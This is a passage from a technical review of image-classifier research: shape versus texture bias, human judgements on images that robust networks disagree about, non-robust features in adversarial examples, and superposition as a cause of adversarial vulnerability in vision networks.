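which is 0 if the classes remain as separable as before. They used Gaussian blur to reduce texture and, in place of shuffling, a smooth warping of the image that creates no seams. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. This reverses the order that Burgert and colleagues had found.

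The correction also has weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues criticize the earlier shape measurements because shifting an image by five pixels changes them sharply without changing the object's class. But their measurements also record where in the image each pattern lies, so warping could change them a lot while leaving the object easy to recognize. The measurements would then exaggerate the damage from warping and make the networks seem to tolerate it well. Blur removes shape as well as texture, and a similar blur left only 66% of the shape in Burgert and colleagues' measurements. As in the earlier filtering experiments, networks may also fail on blurred images only because they never trained on any.

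Whether convolutional networks depend more on shape or texture thus seems to vary with how each cue is removed. Differences between networks under the same alteration are easier to interpret.

### Architecture and training recipe

The basic and modern ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but without local shape the basic one kept 28% of its accuracy and the modern one kept 62%. The basic version was trained for 100 epochs with only random crops and flips. The modern one was trained for 600 epochs with RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and random erasing, which blanks out rectangles. ConvNeXt, which has a similar number of weights and also used a modern recipe, kept 61%. The training recipe therefore accounts for a difference of 34 points, while changing from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt brought no visible gain. ConvNeXtV2 kept 3 points more than the modern ResNet-50, but it was also pre-trained on a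 much larger version of ImageNet.

CutMix and random erasing put straight edges into the training images, so the modern ResNet-50 might do better on shuffled images simply because it was trained on similar seams. Burgert and colleagues mention such similarities between training and test images as a limitation. Their control suggests that this is a minor factor, at least on the 4 × 4 grid, because modern training raised accuracy by 29 points on shuffled images but by only 6 on intact images with seams.

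A modern training recipe doesn't help every architecture equally. Without local shape, EfficientNet kept only 24% and MobileNetV3 22%, although both had long training with strong augmentation. However, MobileNetV3 is very small, with 5 million weights, and EfficientNet was trained on images 456 pixels a side but tested on images of 224. These differences might explain the poor results without any special dependence on local shape.

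The comparison between convolutional networks and transformers is no better controlled. Without local shape, DeiT-B and Swin-B kept about 10 points more than ConvNeXt, but they have three times as many weights. ViT-B is just as large but kept only 2 points more than the modern ResNet-50. The CLIP network came closest to people in every column. It has the same architecture and size as ViT-B, so its advantage must come from its training, which used 400 million captioned images.

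Jiang and colleagues also found that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks to blur and warping. At one fixed blur strength, the five convolutional networks kept 68% of their accuracy on average, and the five transformers kept 84%. For warping, the averages were 72% and 84%. ConvNeXt kept 64% under blur, no more than ResNet-50, even though it had resembled ViT-B in the shuffling test. The networks also differ in size, training data and training recipe, so the gap can't be attributed to attention.

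The same architecture can also learn to rely on different cues depending on its training data. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with a simple recipe on satellite and medical images. Texture mattered much more for the satellite images than for everyday photographs, and colour mattered most for many of the medical images.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

Shape bias is only a rough measure of whether a network recognises images as people do. A more direct approach is to find images that networks classify differently and ask people which label is correct. Reznik and colleagues did this with four adversarially trained networks (ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L), whose robust accuracies range from 42% to 62%.

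They made the images with BigGAN, a generator that turns random numbers and a class label into a picture. For two networks f and g and two classes A and B, they searched for inputs to the generator that minimize

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x),

where x is the resulting picture and f(A | x) is the probability that f gives to class A. The sum is small only when f is confident that the picture shows A and g is equally confident that it shows B. The search worked by trial and error, keeping the better candidates in each round, so it needed no gradients. Since it changed the generator's inputs and not individual pixels, the pictures contain object-like forms, though some are hard to name.

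The four networks form six pairs, and the eight classes, which include lion, golden retriever and race car, form 56 ordered pairs. Reznik and colleagues kept three pictures for each combination of network pair and class pair, or 1,008 in all. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures with no time limit, choosing between the two classes and saying how certain they were. Each picture was judged by ten people.

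On the pictures made to target it, each network matched people's choices about half the time:

| Network | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

These figures look worse than they are. The average over all four networks has to be 50%, because the two networks compared on each image always give opposite answers and every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. The search selects only images on which two networks disagree, so four networks that matched people on nearly every ordinary photograph could still produce the same table.

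An individual network could still have scored well. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, with a realistic amount of variation. That network scored 85% to 88%, while the other three averaged about 38%. The table therefore shows that none of the four is clearly closer to people than the rest. The same was true for pictures on which all ten people agreed, where the networks scored between 45% and 55%.

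Better evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the pictures, so the design does not fix their average agreement at 50%. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, and the best agreed 73.2% of the time. People agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Comparing networks with individuals is fairer than comparing them with the majority, because individuals also sometimes disagree with the majority.

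The 14-point gap applies only to these pictures, which Reznik and colleagues chose because they confused robust networks. Many of the 17 networks are versions of ConvNeXt, Swin or ViT, so they may share weaknesses with the four targeted networks. Nobody searched for pictures that would confuse a particular person in the same way. The gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs. The 17 networks also agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, which suggests that they don't all differ from human judgement in the same way.

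Among the 17 networks, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. Adversarial training only trains a network to give stable answers within 4/255 of the training photographs, so it does not directly shape the network's answers to the generated pictures, which lie well outside that range.

There was weak evidence of a difference between architectures. Reznik and colleagues scored each of the four original networks on pictures made for the other three, and agreement ranged from 64.6% to 72.0%. When they took people's certainty into account, both convolutional networks came closer to people than either transformer did. But each network was scored on a different set of pictures, the training recipes were not identical, and there was only one trained copy of each network. Reznik and colleagues make no causal claim about architecture.

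The study included no networks without adversarial training, so it can't show whether such training makes networks' judgements more or less like people's. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images in which, when a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.

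## Features that adversarial perturbations use

The networks in these tests relied on shapes, textures and colours that people can see. Photographs also contain patterns too faint for people to notice, and some of them predict the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks learn these patterns because they help with classification, and that adversarial perturbations can succeed by changing them.

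### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

In their account, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = ±1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label,

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

and robust if it still does so after the worst change δ within the attacker's budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

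A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. In the earlier example, a low-frequency pattern has strength ±10, a high-frequency pattern has strength ±1, and an attacker can change either by 2. After scaling, both agree perfectly with the label and have a usefulness of 1. The attack lowers this to 0.8 for the low-frequency pattern and to −1 for the high-frequency one. Ordinary training rewards agreement only on unaltered images, so it doesn't penalize the network for using the high-frequency pattern.

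Training can favour faint patterns that a small perturbation can change. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two Gaussian clouds of data with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier uses the weights Σ⁻¹μ, so a faint pattern gets a large weight if it varies little within each class. Suppose one pattern has mean ±1 and variance 1, and another has mean ±0.1 and variance 0.0025, which gives them weights of 1 and 40. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but a change of length 0.125 moves the average member of a class to the decision boundary. A classifier that ignores the faint pattern is right only 84.1% of the time, but the change has to be of length 1 to move the average member to its boundary.

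For a slightly simplified attacker with a small budget, they prove that adversarial training replaces Σ by

½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the budget grows. With 1/λ = 0.1, the two weights become 0.84 and 0.85, the distance to the boundary rises to 0.77, and accuracy falls to about 86%.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

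1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. Pick a target class for every training image, either at random or by moving one place along the list of classes, so that every image of class 3 gets class 4.
3. Perturb the image with 100 steps of PGD until the ResNet-50 assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class, train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

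The perturbations had an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animals into nine classes. Both budgets allow a typical change of about two colour steps per pixel value. To a person, almost every training label looks wrong. These are the test accuracies:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
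| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy is 10% on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test set keeps these proportions. But a model trained on either set of targets would not learn to do this, because random targets make all nine labels about equally common and shifted targets give dog images a different label.

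Shifted targets are the stricter test because they pair everything a person can see in the training images with the wrong label, so a network that learned the visible content would fail on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct class for 43.7% of test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network instead, the network trained on them gave the correct class for 5.8% and the shifted class for 65.5%, so it had learned the visible content.

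Visible features may partly explain the result for random targets. A perturbation towards "cat" can make an image look very slightly more like a cat, and even with perturbations from the adversarially trained network, a new network learned enough to reach 25.2% accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues cite a reply by Gabriel Goh, who measured this leakage and found that it yields only a little accuracy. Leakage is unlikely to explain the result for shifted targets, because the visible content there would lead a network away from the correct answer.

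"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also describes training images built to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network responds to. Each began as an unrelated photograph and was changed until that network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original training image. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way had 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% accuracy under PGD at an l2 budget of 0.5. At that budget, ordinary training on the original images gives 0% accuracy, and adversarial training gives 70.9%.

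### Transfer between architectures

A perturbation computed for one network often causes errors in another, which researchers call transfer. Non-robust features may explain transfer because if two networks have learned the same faint pattern, reversing it causes errors in both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the shifted-target images made with the ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on ordinary test images after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This result fits the explanation, but it comes from only five architectures. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might also score high on both measures for some other reason.

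Better evidence comes from a reply by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others. A network trained on these perturbations did not learn to classify ordinary images. The perturbations that transfer therefore seem to be the ones that contain useful features. The result also means that some adversarial perturbations don't use non-robust features at all, as Ilyas and colleagues accept.

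### Training without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that a pattern can predict labels without being useful for anything else. They made images whose labels depend only on faint perturbations, and trained networks on them using ordinary supervised training and three methods that use no labels. These were contrastive learning, which matches two altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and diffusion modelling, which removes noise. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the features each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary images.

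On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised training, but 0.141 with the diffusion model and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training.

The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Each altered image still shows its original, unrelated content, which is much stronger than the perturbation. Without labels, little in training pushes the network to represent the perturbation, and contrastive learning also crops and recolours the images, which can destroy a faint pattern. The experiment therefore shows that methods without labels tend not to represent these patterns, but it doesn't show the original claim, that the patterns fail to predict the class in ordinary photographs. The ratio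 of 0.307 is also well above chance, which would be about 0.13 for a network with 79% accuracy on ordinary images.

Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3, all trained with labels, but poorly between ResNets trained with labels and ResNets trained without them. They inferred that the kind of training matters more for transfer than the architecture does. However, all three supervised networks are convolutional, so the comparison provides little evidence about transformers.

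Some of the poor transfer also comes from the choice of attack. An attack on the contrastive loss lowered a contrastive network's classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's representation of an image as far as possible from its original value, lowered accuracy to 33.2%.

Li and colleagues also retested the claim that robust features in the training data can make a network robust. They trained a network on images meant to contain only robust features. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 18.9% at an l2 budget of 0.5, close to the earlier PGD result, but only 12.4% at an l∞ budget of 4/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reported accuracy at 8/255 of 61.6% after adversarial training, but 2.0% after ordinary training on the supposedly robust images. By their measurements, those images still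 contain non-robust features.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment and again found that the networks could classify ordinary images. This supports the central result of Ilyas and colleagues, that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class, and that supervised networks can learn these patterns even when the visible content suggests a different class. Researchers do not yet know how many adversarial perturbations use them.

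To estimate this, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way as the one under attack, starting from different random weights. They compared the four networks' average output for the original image x with that for the attacked image x′:

D(x, x′) / average D between clean images of the two classes.

Here D is a distance between two sets of class probabilities. A ratio near 1 means the perturbation also changes the class the other networks predict. A ratio near 0 means the perturbation relies on a quirk of one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

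Weak attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 often exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed features it shared with the other networks. The two kinds of perturbation also behaved differently when the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the attacked images. Ordinary PGD perturbations at 16/255 still produced the target class 95% of the time, but for 86% of the perturbations designed not to transfer, the network gave the correct class again.

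The ratio alone can't explain transfer, because its definition of a feature depends on transfer. The test with altered images is separate evidence that the distinction is real, though Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum rather than two distinct groups.

Their result also affects how to interpret the earlier test by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, in which perturbations of one colour step hardly transferred between ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-101. Such weak perturbations may mostly exploit quirks of one set of weights and might not transfer to a second ResNet-101 either, so the poor transfer need not mean that the architectures use different features. It should be compared with transfer between models of the same architecture at the same perturbation budget.

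Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimization protects mainly against bugs. That might explain why it was associated with much higher accuracy for ViT-B/16 under perturbations of up to a quarter of a colour step, although their study tested only convolutional networks.

### Too few dimensions for the classes

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) examines how the network's internal representation makes an attack possible, whereas non-robust features describe what the attack changes in the image. The paper defines a feature as a direction in a hidden layer. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap and activating one feature changes the readings of others.

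They studied this in a small linear network. Its input lists the evidence for each of k classes, with most values zero, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network compresses the input x to h = Wx, which has only m dimensions, and computes the score of class c as w_c · h. A perturbation δ raises the score of target class t relative to that of source class s by

(w_t − w_s) · Wδ.

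For a perturbation of fixed length, this is largest when

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The trained networks read and wrote the evidence for each class along roughly the same direction, so the change to the evidence for class i is proportional to wᵢ · (w_t − w_s). The attack therefore also changes the evidence for classes other than the source and target if their directions overlap with w_t − w_s.

Take four classes in two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The input contains evidence a for class 1 and nothing else. To move from class 1 to class 2, the attack follows w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1), which gives changes in the proportions −1, 1, 1 and −1:

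| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score before | a | 0 | −a | 0 |
| Change in evidence | −a/4 | a/4 | a/4 | −a/4 |
| Evidence after | 3a/4 | a/4 | a/4 | −a/4 |
| Score after | a/2 | a/2 | −a/2 | −a/2 |

The network now ties classes 1 and 2, although class 1 still has three times the evidence of any other class. Evidence for class 3 counts against class 1, because their directions are opposite, and removing evidence for class 4 helps class 2 in the same way. (If evidence can't be negative, the change (a/3)(−1, 1, 1, 0) also produces a tie, and class 1 still has twice the evidence of any other.)

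With four dimensions and four orthogonal directions, each score equals the evidence for its class, so classes 1 and 2 tie only when the evidence for both is equal. The shortest change that produces a tie has length 0.71a, compared with 0.5a in the compressed network.

The compressed network can also fail without an attacker. For example, if the evidence for classes 1 to 4 is 1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0, their scores are 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, so the network picks class 2 even though class 1 has the most evidence. Such errors are rare when most values are zero, because opposite classes seldom appear together. An attacker can produce combinations that almost never occur in ordinary data.

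### Computed attacks and the formula

Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, to compare PGD perturbations with those given by the formula. The average similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about 0. Adding a ReLU to the output hardly changed the results for the two larger networks. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reached 0.55 on the largest network.

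A high cosine between the PGD perturbation and the direction the formula predicts doesn't show that superposition caused the vulnerability. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which in a linear network is Wᵀ(Σ p_c w_c − w_s), where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. When one rival class dominates, this gradient points in the predicted direction. The formula also holds without compression.

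Changing the amount of compression is a better test. When m equalled k, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. This follows almost directly from the design, because Stevinson and colleagues recomputed the correct class after each perturbation, and an uncompressed network can read off the evidence exactly. Their results for intermediate amounts of compression are more informative. These are robust accuracies at an l2 budget of 0.2:

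| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

In this toy task, superposition causes vulnerability. Both the number of classes and the compression increase along each row, and more classes make the task harder. But the number of classes alone can't explain the results, because the network with 10 classes in five dimensions kept 87.2%, while the one with 8 classes in two dimensions kept 11.1%.

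### Transfer and the arrangement of features

Superposition also offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. The formula depends only on the inner products of the feature directions, which stay the same when all the directions are rotated together. Two networks whose features differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attacks.

If the arrangement differs in any other way, an attack can fail completely. In the four-class example, suppose a second network places class 4 opposite class 1 and class 3 opposite class 2. The perturbed evidence (3a/4, a/4, a/4, −a/4) then gives class 1 a score of a, class 4 a score of −a, and the others 0. The second network gives the same scores without the perturbation.

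Stevinson and colleagues varied the training data to control how similarly networks arranged the classes. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. Coupling the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. When neighbouring classes in a ring tended to be active together, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

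This is compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which perturbations transfer because networks learn some of the same patterns from similar data. In the toy experiment, transfer also required the networks to arrange their features similarly. All the networks in that experiment had the same architecture, so it didn't test transfer between architectures.

### Bottlenecks in vision transformers

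Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. For each successful attack, they compared how strongly the perturbation pushed each class score with w_c · (w_t − w_s), which depends only on the last layer's weights for that class (c), the target class (t) and the source class (s). They left out the source and target classes' own scores because those would correlate in any case. In the table, overlap is the average absolute cosine between pairs of class directions, and the attack is PGD at 2/255.

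| Dimensions | Correlation | Overlap | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The geometry of the last layer predicts the side effects of an attack well when the bottleneck is narrow. Part of this predictability is unavoidable, because two numbers determine all changes in the ten class scores when the bottleneck is two-dimensional. An attack then has little freedom in how it affects the other classes.

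In a ResNet-50 with the same kind of bottleneck, the correlation fell from 0.80 with two dimensions to 0.33 with ten, while clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, so low clean accuracy doesn't explain the pattern. An MLP-Mixer showed the same trend, although it uses neither convolution with overlapping filters nor attention, so the link between overlap and the form of an attack doesn't depend on one architecture.

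The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Overlap fell to a fifth of its highest value, yet accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. Stevinson and colleagues present these figures as evidence against a general loss of capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as the bottleneck tightened. But if overlap in the last layer were the main weakness, removing most of it should have made the transformer much more robust. The attack probably exploited other weaknesses, perhaps in earlier layers.

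The researchers note that their experiments show superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

Training can also compress a network's classes into fewer dimensions, even without a bottleneck in the architecture. In a transformer with 384 dimensions, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

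Pretraining can remove the shared arrangement of classes that is supposed to explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together in every run. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k and ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was near 100%, and the classes were roughly equally spaced, in a different order each time. If the explanation is right, perturbations should transfer less between the pretrained networks, which would be worth testing.

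### Superposition after adversarial training

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training might reduce it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. In one pair of networks, the average overlap between features was about twice as large without adversarial training. Making the features sparser increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable.

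Vulnerability did not always increase with superposition. It dipped when features formed opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted. The arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis could not directly measure superposition in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage, PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many dictionary features as clean images, while one-step attacks barely changed the number. Both results fit the theory, but better reconstruction could also mean that a robust network's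 activity is simpler for some other reason. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness.

They also suggest an interpretation of the relabelling experiment. If a perturbation works by activating many useful features at once, a network trained on perturbed images could learn those features. This would connect superposition to non-robust features, but they did not test this interpretation.

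Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase superposition. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to a layer with N neurons and computed each dictionary feature's share pᵢ of the total activity. Their measure of superposition is

ψ = e^H / N, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If 200 features have equal shares in a layer of 100 neurons, ψ is 2. Adversarial training raised the number of effective features, e^H, by up to 100% on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features, while late layers ended up with up to four times as many as before.

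Bereska and colleagues' results are evidence against a simple rule that less superposition means more robustness. They don't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis's results. Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks push adversarial training towards fewer features, and Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18s had to separate 1,000 classes. Both studies also depend on how well the autoencoders recover a network's features, and the feature count changes with the size of the dictionary.
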